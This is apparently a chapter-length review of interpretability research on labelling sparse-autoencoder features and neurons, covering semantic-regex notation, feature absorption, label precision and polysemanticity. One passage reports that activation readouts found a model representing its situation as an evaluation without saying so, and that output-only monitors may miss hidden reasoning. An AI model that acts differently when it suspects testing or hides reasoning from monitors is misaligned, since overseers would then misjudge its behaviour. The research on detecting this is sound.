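One way to get more exact labels is to instruct the labeler to be specific. *SAGE* (2025) describes an AI agent instructed to prefer "English -tion suffixes" to "English words", and "Python import statements" to "programming". The agent writes several hypotheses about a feature, and each must be testable by running the model on new text. At least one must be a negative control, a guess about text that should leave the feature inactive.

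*SAEExplainer* uses a feature's activations to train the model that writes the labels. The trained model's label for the Dart feature named the programming language and two objects common in Dart code. Texts written from this label activated the feature strongly.

Testing a label on texts written from it mainly measures precision. If a feature responded to Dart and a dozen other languages, every text written from the label "Dart code" would activate it, and the label would look perfect despite very low recall. Scoring labels only on such texts therefore tends to favour labels that are too narrow. Negative controls can catch this, but only if the agent happens to guess what the label leaves out.

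### Semantic regexes

Boggust and her colleagues, at MIT and Apple, took up the suggestion to use a notation with strict rules. They based theirs on regular expressions, which programmers use to search for patterns in text. To design it, they looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added a component whenever they found a recurring pattern it couldn't yet express. They stopped when the notation could describe every feature they had examined.

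Three kinds of component, which they call primitives, match text. Modifiers restrict or combine them.

| Expression | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `[:symbol color:]` | exactly this string | "a splash of color" |
| `[:lexeme color:]` | any grammatical form of the word | "a coloring book" |
| `[:field color:]` | anything in this domain of meaning | "blue jeans" |
| `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | the inner pattern, but only in this context | "a blue state", though not "blue skies" |

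Components written side by side must occur in that order. A vertical bar means "or", so `[:field color:]([:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:])[:field color:]` matches both "black and white" and "green or yellow". A question mark makes the component before it optional, so `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes the expressions. It sees ten of a feature's strongest activating examples, with the active tokens marked, and a short explanation of the notation with four worked cases. In one of these cases, the examples are three lines of computer code, including `p = 0 for q in qlist`, and the only marked token in each line is "for". The instructions tell the model to look at the marked tokens first. Here they are the same string every time, so the right primitive is a symbol. (If they had been "run", "ran" and "running",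 it would have been a lexeme, and if they had been "jog" and "sprint", a field.) The model then looks at what the passages are about. All three are code, which `[:symbol for:]` doesn't convey by itself, so the model adds a context:

`@{:context coding:}([:symbol for:])`

This says in a few characters that the feature responds to the word "for" in code and ignores it in "a present for Anna".

### How well the notation works

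Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with ordinary English labels on features from two language models, GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. They produced the English labels using two methods. OpenAI's method gives the labelling model a list of tokens with their activation strengths, while Paulo and colleagues' method gives it passages with the active tokens marked.

| Kind of label | Detection score, GPT-2 | Detection score, Gemma-2-2B (smaller autoencoder) | Median length in characters | Identical on repeated runs |
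|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, from lists of tokens | 0.79 | 0.78 | 55 | 12.2% |
| English, from marked passages | 0.86 | 0.86 | 139 | 0.0% |
| Semantic regex | 0.81 | 0.79 | 41 | 33.6% |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as English labels. This is fair for English labels written with OpenAI's older method. But English labels written from marked passages did better on average than semantic regexes in 17 of 18 comparisons, which covered six measures and three sets of features. The gaps were often small, and in five of the 18 comparisons a statistical test confirmed that semantic regexes were at most 5 per cent worse. The gap was larger on some measures. For example, when a model ranked passages by how well they fitted the label, the score for GPT-2 was 0.66 with semantic regexes and 0.78 with the better English labels.

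Some of the gap may come from the models that write and read the labels, since they were trained on vast amounts of English but given only a brief explanation of the notation. Boggust and her colleagues saw them make grammatical mistakes in the notation. But using a more capable model, GPT-4o, barely changed the detection score for semantic regexes, which was 0.82, compared with 0.86 for the better English labels.

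The notation's clearer advantage is consistency. Boggust and colleagues took five features from each layer of GPT-2 and had each method label every feature five times, using different random samples of its activating examples. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6 per cent of the time. Consistent labels should make duplicate features easier to find. For instance, two features in different layers of Gemma-2-2B both respond to the word "Advertisement". Their English labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but both semantic regexes were `[:symbol Advertisement:]`.

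The 0.0 per cent mostly reflects length, since a sentence of 139 characters will hardly ever come out the same twice, even if its meaning doesn't change. The label in the notation also changed about two times in three. And consistency is easy to get by being vague, since a method that labelled every feature `[:field word:]` would be perfectly consistent. A small vocabulary of short expressions makes it more likely that one feature gets the same label twice, but also that two different features get the same label, which is the problem McCann describes. Boggust and colleagues tested only how often one feature got the same label.

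They also tested whether people understand the notation. Twenty-four AI experts from their own organisation read labels for 12 GPT-2 features. For each label, the experts wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The researchers ran the phrases through the model and subtracted the activation on the near miss from the highest activation among the other three. A large difference means the person knew where the feature's boundary lay. On average, people did at least as well with semantic regexes on 9 of the 12 features.

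The mistakes people made with English labels are a good argument for precision. One feature responds to "expected to". Its English label added that the phrase often indicates "anticipation or prediction regarding future events or outcomes". One participant offered a sentence about not knowing the meaning of "expected to" as a near miss, because nobody in it anticipates anything, but it activated the feature strongly. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, gives readers no reason to make this mistake. Another feature responds to times followed by "p.m.", and a reader of its English label wrote an evening time without "p.m.".

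More detail sometimes helped, though. A feature for days of the week responds best when the day appears in a full sentence. People who read `[:field days of the week:]` often wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. People who read the English label, which mentioned "specific events", wrote longer phrases that activated it more strongly.

The study is small, with about six people reading each label. Boggust and colleagues also chose features for which both labels were already accurate, so they tested how well people understand good labels, and the result is weak evidence about the labels a machine typically produces. But the study does answer Huang's worry about training, because participants had only a short description of the notation and one example, yet they asked more questions about the English labels than about the notation.

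### Where the notation stops being exact

`[:symbol for:]` is nearly as exact as a label can be, although the rules don't specify whether a symbol also matches the word with a capital letter. A computer can check it against any text without knowing what the text means. A field is much less exact, because to decide whether `[:field color:]` fits "beige", "rust" or "transparent", a reader has to use the everyday concept COLOUR, which the notation doesn't define. Contexts also require a reader to judge, for example, whether a passage is about politics.

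Boggust and colleagues, for example, describe a feature that responds to the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift, but was labeled `[:field musician:]`. That label wrongly suggests that the word "guitarist" should activate the feature strongly. They propose finer components, such as `[:field musician.name:]`, which would exclude "guitarist", but a reader would still have to decide whether an actor who once released a single is a musician.

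One of the worked examples in their own prompt has a looser label. Its three passages are about a law on extradition, a dispute over the protection of asylum seekers in Israel, and an appeal to the Dutch authorities to do more for human rights workers. The example's answer for all three is `[:field human rights legislation:]`. An appeal to the authorities isn't legislation, so the label fits the third passage only if the reader interprets "legislation" broadly.

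The notation specifies exactly how the parts of a label relate (this word, then that one, in such a context), but it doesn't define the parts, so their meaning depends on whoever reads the label. In the experiments the reader was GPT-4o-mini, so the label `[:field furniture:]` would have covered bookends if GPT-4o-mini classified them as furniture. Defenders of definitions had the same difficulty, because every chain of definitions ends in undefined concepts.

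Boggust and colleagues wrote semantic regexes for 1,000 features in every layer and found that later layers needed longer expressions with a larger share of fields. They reasonably take this as a sign that later features are more abstract. It also means that the notation is most exact for features that respond to particular words, which are already the easiest to describe in English.

A stricter notation could replace a field such as `[:field color:]` with a list of colour words, which would give a label that a computer can check. But the list would leave out any colours the programmer forgot, and it would count "blue" in "feeling blue" unless somebody added a rule against it. With enough exceptions, it would become the kind of list that Socrates rejected, because it would be exact but would give little help to anyone who wants to know what the feature is for.

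### Free-text readouts

Anthropic, whose researchers did much of the early work on sparse autoencoders, has meanwhile moved towards looser descriptions. Its interpretability team long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned to research that could help AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Monitors that read only what a model writes may miss more as a result, which increases the need for tools that examine its activations.

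Several of these tools produce ordinary prose. In December 2025, Anthropic described Activation Oracles, language models it trained to answer questions about their own activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents a technique for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does.

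Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built an autoencoder whose middle stage is English text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy of a language model turns an activation into a description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They train the two copies together and reward them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features for people to label, whereas this method produces the descriptions itself.

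Such a description makes a different kind of claim from a label. A label such as "active on third-person singular verbs" covers every input to the feature, so one can count how often it is wrong. A readout describes what a model represents at one point in one text, for instance that the conversation is a test. A readout can be false, but precision, recall and the definitional standard don't directly apply to it because it doesn't pick out a set of inputs.

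Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. The second copy only has to rebuild the activation, and in principle it could do so from odd word choices that mean nothing to a person, even if the plain meaning of the text were wrong. They found the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this. They checked these findings by other means, such as changing the prompt or using a different interpretability technique.

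That kind of check is practical when investigating a few puzzling cases, but much less so when a program has to read descriptions of millions of activations a day. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research. Lindsey calls it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations.

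## How well do labels and human concepts fit machine features when measured?

A label can fit a feature badly because the wording is wrong or because no human concept matches the feature. Stricter instructions and notations help only when the wording is the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested how closely features match human concepts by taking concepts with exact definitions, such as "starts with b", and looking for features that activate in the same cases.

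### Three grades of match

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three grades of match between a concept and a feature. A feature detects a concept if it is active on all the concept's instances. Detection is easy, because a feature that is active on everything detects every concept. A feature separates a concept if it is active on all the concept's instances and on nothing else in the data. Separation is the definitional standard, applied to a human concept instead of a label.

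To approximate the concept CAT, a feature has to fit it with at most a small error across the whole space of possible activations, including regions where there is no data. Suppose the data contain only cats and cars. A feature that is active on anything furry separates the two, but it doesn't approximate CAT, because it would also be active on dogs. Philosophers ask for something similar when they test a definition on imagined cases.

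A group of features can also match a concept, if we count the group as active only when all its members are. In a standard autoencoder, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. One boundary can separate a concept at the edge of the data, but a concept surrounded by others needs several. In a two-dimensional artificial data set, the best single feature for a surrounded concept had an F1 of 0.405, while seven features together reached 0.887. On photographs, five features together raised the F1 for the tench, a freshwater fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. But if a non-instance lies among the instances (strictly, inside the smallest convex region that contains them), no number of flat boundaries combined this way will separate the concept.

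These results describe what an autoencoder could learn. What training actually makes it learn is a separate question, and the first-letter test addresses it.

### The first-letter test

The researchers used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and took the 168,964 tokens in its vocabulary that consist only of English letters. They put each token after two lines of examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and recorded the model's activations at layer 12. They ran 36 autoencoders on these activations. The autoencoders had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and varied in how many were active at once. Some were of the standard type, in which a feature is active whenever its score is above zero, and the rest were of the Top-K type, in which only the K features with the highest scores stay active.

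For each letter in each autoencoder, Zhang and colleagues chose the most specific feature that was active on at least 70 per cent of the tokens beginning with that letter. They counted this feature as a close match if at least 70 per cent of the tokens it was active on began with the letter. This is much more lenient than the definitional standard, yet only 5 per cent of the 936 pairs of autoencoder and letter passed (9 per cent for Top-K autoencoders and 2 per cent for standard ones). When they chose the feature with the best F1 instead, 5 per cent again passed. No feature in any of the 36 autoencoders matched a letter exactly.

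The feature was usually broader than the letter. In 55 per cent of pairs, it covered no other whole letter but was active on many tokens that began with something else. These features were active on a median of 97 per cent of the letter's tokens, but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total as the letter has. Labelling such a feature "starts with b" gives a precision of about 0.97 and a recall of about 0.97 ÷ 2.7, or 0.36, for an F1 of roughly 0.5. In most of the remaining pairs, the feature also covered at least one other whole letter.

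Zhang and colleagues describe the usual feature as responding to "the letter near the start". Depending on the letter, it was active on 25 to 90 per cent of tokens with the letter in second but not first place, and on 3 to 27 per cent of tokens with the letter in neither place. Their examples for b, "getBean" and "listBox", don't fit this description very well, because B is the fourth letter of one and the fifth of the other. In both, B begins the second of two words that programmers have run together, so the feature may also respond to the starts of words inside a token. The feature for b was inactive on some tokens that do begin with b, many of them Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-", whose first letter the model represents only weakly.

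To find better descriptions, the researchers also showed a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, 30 tokens that activate a feature and 30 that don't, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words. In a separate query, Claude saw only the rule and picked out the tokens that satisfied it. The rule for the b feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out sample contained a fixed number of tokens from each group, so an overly broad rule had few chances to match tokens it shouldn't. On samples like this, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 and "starts with the letter" only 0.56. On the whole vocabulary, Claude's rules and four simple descriptions each had a median F1 between 0.55 and 0.65.

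"Starts with b" has an exact definition, and anyone can apply it to any token without the doubts people have about whether bookends are furniture. The misfit therefore can't come from vagueness in the human concept. The model also has the information, since a simple classifier trained on the same activations named the first letter correctly 95.8 per cent of the time. That classifier uses flat boundaries, so the geometry of the activations apparently allowed much better letter features than the autoencoders learned. But training rewards an autoencoder only for rebuilding the activations from a few features, and some other way of dividing up the tokens evidently does that better.

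The 5 per cent figure comes from one layer of one small model, with a prompt about spelling, and it may not hold for concepts such as BIRD or for larger models. Zhang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so some of the extra tokens may barely activate the feature. A higher threshold might improve the match, as it did for the Arabic-script feature. They also counted each token once, however common it is, so the figures don't measure how often a label would be wrong on ordinary text.

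Some features lined up with human categories. The researchers looked for pairs in which at least 70 per cent of one feature's tokens also activated a wider feature. When the wider feature was active on less than 1 per cent of tokens, 70 per cent of the pairs passed a test of whether the narrower feature was a kind of the wider one. For example, features for Reuters and CNN both fell under a feature for news media. But in most pairs the wider feature was active much more often, and when it was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, only 3 per cent of the pairs passed.

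### Feature absorption

Some features have exceptions you wouldn't expect from their labels. An expert using *DECODE* found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". Another feature in the same autoencoder was active only on "state". David Chanin and colleagues named this pattern feature absorption. A feature seems to follow a concept but is inactive on some instances of it, and another feature is active on those instead. Each label looked right by itself, and the expert noticed the gap only by reading the two features' examples side by side.

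The usual explanation is that training penalises an autoencoder for having many active features. If the "state" feature already encodes the fact that the word begins with "sta", activating the general feature too increases the penalty and hardly improves the reconstruction. On this account, the narrower feature (the child) has absorbed part of the broader one (the parent).

Zhang and colleagues think that "parent" and "child" are often the wrong words for the features involved in absorption. In one of their smaller autoencoders, the feature for s was inactive on 682 tokens that begin with s. A feature for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them, but it was also active on "estanding", which doesn't begin with s. Only about one in 10,000 absorbing features lay inside the feature it took tokens from. This is weak evidence, because an absorbing feature is by definition active where the other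 one isn't. Stronger evidence is that about half of the absorbing features' tokens began with a different letter. Many of these features responded to a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". So a feature for the meaning of "home" may take over a token that a person would expect the feature for h to cover. On this reading, absorption is an overlap between two of the model's own categories, and neither has to be a subtype of the other.

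How often it happens depends on how many features the autoencoder allows to be active at once. These figures are for Top-K autoencoders with about 65,000 features, averaged over the 26 letters. They describe the feature most closely aligned with each letter, except that the second column also takes into account a few others that help to cover the letter:

| Features active per token | Letter's tokens on which only a narrower feature is active | Recall of the label "starts with this letter" | F1 of that label | Letters of which the feature covers at least half |
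|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| 160 | 4% | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 | 8.9 |

With 40 active features, the label is mostly right about the tokens that activate the feature, but the feature is usually inactive on more than half of the tokens for its letter. With 640, absorption no longer causes these gaps, but the feature activates on most of the tokens for each of about nine letters. The letter does not describe the feature well in any of the three settings.

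Some exceptions also result more from the autoencoder's rules than from the model. When K was 20, the letter feature's score was above zero on 85 to 96 per cent of the tokens where a narrower feature had replaced it. In a standard autoencoder, that score would have made the feature active, but here other features outranked it.

A label can mention an exception if there is only one. "Words that start with 'sta', except 'state'" is short, exact and easy to check. Such a label is much harder to write for the letter features, because each absorbing feature typically accounted for only about 1 per cent of the missing tokens. Together they accounted for 50 to 71 per cent, so an exact label would need a long list of unrelated words.

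### Labels that are too broad

"Starts with b" is too narrow a label for most of the b features, but the labels that language models write tend to be too broad. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) encountered overly broad labels when they built a detector of AI-written text from labelled features of Gemma-2-2B, described in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They needed accurate labels so that a teacher or editor could see why the detector had flagged a text.

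They explain the problem with a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the text collection, the examples don't show that "Hello" matters, and the labelling model will probably write something like "the word Tom". That label gets a perfect score because the test passages come from the same collection. More passages of the same sort wouldn't reveal the mistake, so someone has to write "Goodbye Tom" and check whether the feature is active.

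To find out how common such labels were, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn a subset of them into regular expressions, which a computer can match against text without judgment. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 0.995. The rest were too broad, some much more than others. The researchers call this check informal, and it probably makes labels look better than they are, because it works best for labels about particular strings, which are the easiest to get exactly right. For example, a regular expression can easily capture "the word 'thorough'", but not "subjective value judgment descriptors".

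A label's score also depends on the kind of text used to write and test the label, so it may not carry over to another kind. For the detector, Dugan and colleagues wanted features whose labels predicted their activity with a correlation of at least 0.7. When they used general text to write and test the labels, about half of the features in a set of ready-made autoencoders passed, but only about a third of the same features passed when they used academic peer reviews.

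Imperfect labels were still useful. The researchers gave another model, Gemini, one label at a time and asked it to rewrite a document to remove only what the label described. They compared the resulting change in the detector's verdict with the contribution they had calculated for that feature. The rank correlation between the two was 0.69 to 0.81 on peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 on general text. In one set of features for peer reviews, it was 0.78 for the quarter with the lowest-scoring labels and 0.87 for the quarter with the highest. More accurate labels seem to be more useful for editing, though all the labels compared had already passed the 0.7 threshold.

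Labels can also be too narrow. The GPT-2 neuron labels that Huang and colleagues tested left out even more than they wrongly included. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things, and a label that names only one of them misses the others. Zhang and colleagues also had Claude write rules for features chosen at random, without starting from a letter. Claude found a rule for 79 per cent of the features, but only 26 per cent of the features had a rule that passed a test on held-out tokens. A rule passed if the share of activating tokens it accepted and the share of other tokens it rejected averaged at least 75 per cent, which is low compared with the definitional standard.

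### Labels that are wrong altogether

Researchers often use published labels as the correct answers when they train or test something else. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the model Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own features. The model received a feature's direction and had to produce the feature's Neuronpedia label. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then rated how closely each new description agreed with the Neuronpedia label.

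The researchers examined 100 descriptions with the lowest rating. In 43.5 per cent of cases, they found that the Neuronpedia label was ambiguous or wrong. In about 27 per cent, the trained model had made a real mistake. In 18 per cent, the feature was active too rarely to provide enough examples to characterise it, and in 11 per cent, GPT-4.1-mini had misjudged two descriptions that agreed. Neuronpedia wrongly labelled one feature, which responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not", as technical terms for computational processes. The trained model correctly described it as phrases that mark a comparison or contrast.

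The 43.5 per cent figure does not apply to Neuronpedia's labels as a whole, because Li and colleagues looked only at the worst disagreements, where a bad label is much more likely than in a random sample. Their other results do suggest that the labels have a more general weakness. When a model predicted how strongly features would respond to text, the average correlation with the real activity was 0.43 using Neuronpedia's labels and about 0.45 using the trained model's descriptions. The trained model had learned from those same labels, and may have done slightly better because mistakes that follow no pattern are hard to learn. The researchers repeated part of the training experiment on Gemma-2-9B, but their error analysis covers only Llama.

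### What experts found when they checked

A bad score doesn't show whether the problem lies in the label or the feature. *DECODE* is meant to help people tell which. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours using it to diagnose the 16,384 features of one autoencoder, trained on layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. They could judge that a feature's labels explained it well, or that the labels had missed a pattern in the wording (such as a shared prefix) or in the context (such as a topic). They could also attribute the problem to the autoencoder, because the feature had no coherent pattern or because two features divided one concept arbitrarily, as with "sta" and "state".

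Each expert fully diagnosed between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. By this estimate, 45 to 51 per cent of the features had good labels, 43 to 46 per cent had no coherent pattern, and only 5 to 9 per cent had a pattern that the labels missed. If these proportions are right, rewriting labels would fix only a small share of the failures.

The diagnoses are rough estimates at best. *DECODE* checks them against a reference set of 233 features, which one author made with help from a language model, Claude Opus 4.8. It measures agreement by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the five categories so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

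| Source of the diagnoses | Macro-F1 against the reference set |
|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds on automatic scores, without experts | 0.36 |
| One expert, by hand and by classifier together | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, by hand only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert's classifier only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The classifiers did badly, and the totals for all 16,384 features depend almost entirely on them. The experts' own diagnoses agreed with the reference set much better, though far from perfectly. The 0.6 figure is hard to interpret, partly because the reference set is one person's considered opinion rather than an independent record of the truth. The set also contains many difficult features, because the software deliberately picks ambiguous ones for people to inspect, so the experts might have done better on ordinary features.

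Fixed thresholds on automatic scores identified only 10 per cent of the features that the reference set listed as having no coherent pattern, and passed 58 per cent of them as well explained. The experts identified 67 to 87 per cent of them. A label can evidently score well on a feature in which a careful reader finds no pattern. But the experts were stricter in general, and accepted only 55 to 75 per cent of the good labels, compared with 84 per cent for the thresholds.

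All four studies examined features of open models with roughly two to nine billion parameters. Three used only models from the Gemma 2 family, and the fourth, by Li and colleagues, used one for part of its work. The studies also measured different things, so their figures of about half (near-perfect labels in one study, well-explained features in another) don't confirm each other. Features of the largest current models may fit human concepts better or worse.

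The experts also disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of them scored between 0.48 and 0.66. They differed mainly over how strict to be when choosing between "well explained" and "no coherent pattern". One expert changed their mind about feature 10361, which the labels described as being about something missing. The expert first rejected the labels because few examples seemed to match, then saw that the examples expressed absence in other words, such as "citation omitted", and decided that the labels were right.

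## How can a family resemblance be told from a jumble of unrelated things?

The expert who at first rejected the labels of feature 10361 mistook a single pattern for a jumble. The opposite mistake is just as easy. If games can belong together without a common property, someone can defend any odd mixture of inputs by calling it a family, and then no neuron or feature would ever count as polysemantic.

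The standard example of a jumble is a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The label "cat face or car front" might fit all and only the images that activate the neuron, as a definition should, and still not show whether it detects one kind of thing or two. Wittgenstein thought that joining descriptions with "or" was only playing with words, which seems right about cats and cars. But he also thought that games form a family without sharing any single property, so the lack of one can't be what makes cats and cars a jumble.

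Some supposedly polysemantic neurons look rather like families. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a study of how a language model handles ethical questions, illustrates the problem with a neuron for both "competitive sports" and "strategic competition", which might respond to the prisoner's dilemma. Sport, strategy and a puzzle from game theory would fit comfortably on Wittgenstein's list. Other cases look hopeless. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in another image network, ResNet50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. (Clocks and combination locks both have round dials with numbers, so this may be a small family with a stranger in it.)

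### What is the cat-and-car neuron doing?

On the usual view, the neuron responds to two unrelated things because the network has more things to represent than it has neurons. A cat's face and a car's front rarely appear in the same place in a picture, so one neuron can represent both with little confusion. Researchers call this superposition. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one explanation of polysemanticity, which is something people observe. If this explanation is right, the pairing is arbitrary, and cats could have shared a neuron with teapots instead.

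The introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons* considers whether a neuron that responds to cats and cars might detect something they share, such as sleekness. If so, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but researchers had found responses only to cats and cars.

Nick Cammarata worked on OpenAI's project to label the neurons of GPT-2 and had helped to establish the usual view. He rejected it in October 2026, by then at the AI company Goodfire. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the famous examples. According to Leiphone's Chinese news report on the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat also activate it, and balls and wheels suppress it. The earlier reading relied on synthetic images, which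 an algorithm adjusts until they activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The network was trained on so many images of cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these synthetic images even when the neuron was detecting something else.

The foxes and flames are the kind of evidence that the sleekness argument needed. If the neuron responds to flames, "cat face or car front" is too narrow a label. But "V shape" has to be tested too, because it is too broad if the neuron is inactive on other V shapes, such as an open book or a flock of geese.

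Cammarata attributes most of the remaining odd mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds cases during training that are related to those it already detects. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction is called a pole. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main function and 7 per cent had two related functions. They did not yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent. He acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as "one thing". That is the point in dispute, so the 90 per cent figure can't show that the usual view is wrong.

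Cammarata's experiments on network size are better evidence. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will mix unrelated things. Leiphone reports that he cut one layer of Inception v1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network, and that all ten neurons were still interpretable. They had become broader, so that one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten separate curve detectors. That layer handles simple shapes, which are fairly alike, so it had few unrelated things to mix. But he also trained improved versions of the whole network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that the smaller ones had, for example, one neuron for many kinds of car where the larger ones had several.

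The evidence from sparse autoencoders is mixed. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that they could split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into purer features, as the usual view predicts. But an autoencoder might also split a neuron for birds into features for ducks and owls, so a successful split doesn't show that the parts are unrelated. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a language model to use superposition in the residual stream (the running total that every layer adds to), where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. So Cammarata could be right about neurons even if the usual view is right about many of the activations that autoencoders decompose.

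Critics have mostly attacked the essay's optimism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to predict text almost as well as they do with all their neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. A large model is therefore a lot of work to read, but each of its neurons could still detect a single pattern.

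Zhang and colleagues count any set of inputs as a concept, so they hold that a neuron is polysemantic only relative to the concepts that people have words for. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a neuron that detects entropy, which would look polysemantic to anyone who lacked that concept. This is a useful warning against trusting first impressions, but as a general account it can't distinguish a family resemblance from a jumble, because it makes every set of inputs equally a concept, including "alpha", Bambrough's name for an arbitrary list of things. People who learn what entropy is can then see what the neuron's inputs have in common, but nobody can learn to see this in the alphas.

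A practical response is to write several labels for each feature and score how much they differ. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf et al., 2025) describes a method for doing this. OpenAI's single label for one GPT-2 XL neuron suggested that it responded to one kind of thing. PRISM gave the same neuron labels for quantities and time periods, for personal experiences or opinions, and for indefinite articles before nouns. These labels differ enough for the neuron to count as highly polysemantic. But the phrase "an hour" fits two of them, and similarity between labels is a poor guide to whether the things they describe belong together. GAME would presumably get a high score too, because labels for chess, football and ring-a-ring-a-roses would also differ a good deal.

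### Chains and clusters

The activating examples may be more informative than the labels. If we arrange them so that similar ones are close together, a family should form one connected cluster and a jumble several separate ones.

*NeuronScope* (2026) did this for a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and found several well-separated clusters. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into subunits by clustering, describes a neuron labelled "mathematical limits and infinity" that was also active on a restaurant called Roscoe's House of Chicken and Waffles and on a sentence about the federal no-fly list. Its subunits included ones for sports statistics, measurements, copyright notices and sounds of distress. The first three all involve numbers, so they may be closer than their labels suggest, but it is hard to see what connects them to sounds of distress.

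Games form clusters too, since board games are more like each other than like ball games. A family resemblance differs from a jumble in having things that lie between its clusters. Table football and marbles, for example, lie somewhere between chess and football, while few things lie between a cat and a car.

A chain of intermediate cases is not enough either, because a long enough chain can connect any two things. Leiphone illustrates recursive generalization with a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers, spreads to yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and ends with broccoli. Similar steps could surely connect lipstick to wild boars. Al Zoubi's objection to historical accounts of the word "game" also applies here, because describing how a neuron spread doesn't explain why it spread that way. The chain would be convincing if we could predict from each step what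 the neuron would add next.

Neighbouring members of a family resemblance usually have more in common than items in a jumble do. In Rosch and Mervis's letter strings, neighbours share four letters out of five, although the strings at the two ends share none. "Diy" and "do it yourself" are linked by meaning, but "iy" and "diy" are linked only by spelling, so the things that neuron responds to are less closely related than the members of a typical family.

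Geometry can also produce a chain of intermediate cases between unrelated things. The features of a standard autoencoder have flat boundaries, so a feature that is active on two lists of activations is also active on every mixture of them. A blend of the activations for a cat and a car would therefore activate a cat-and-car feature even if the pairing were arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect in artificial data made of overlapping clusters, none of which was a subtype of another. The region that the autoencoder's features marked out for an inner cluster covered 92 to 95 per cent of its outer neighbour, while the outer neighbour's region covered only 70 to 73 per cent of the inner cluster. The inner clusters looked like broader categories only because of their position.

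### Sorting new cases

Nobody can predict the next alpha, but researchers can test whether a neuron's label predicts what activates it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents study and describe neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. From a description alone, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

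These neurons are clearly not inscrutable, but a jumble can pass such a test, because anyone who has the label "cat face or car front" can sort new cats and cars correctly. A harder test would hold back a whole kind of example. After seeing board games, card games and ball games, most people would probably say that hopscotch belongs with them and a combination lock does not. People who saw only cat faces would have no reason to include cars. If they saw cats, cars and foxes, they might notice the V shape and predict that the flames belong too.

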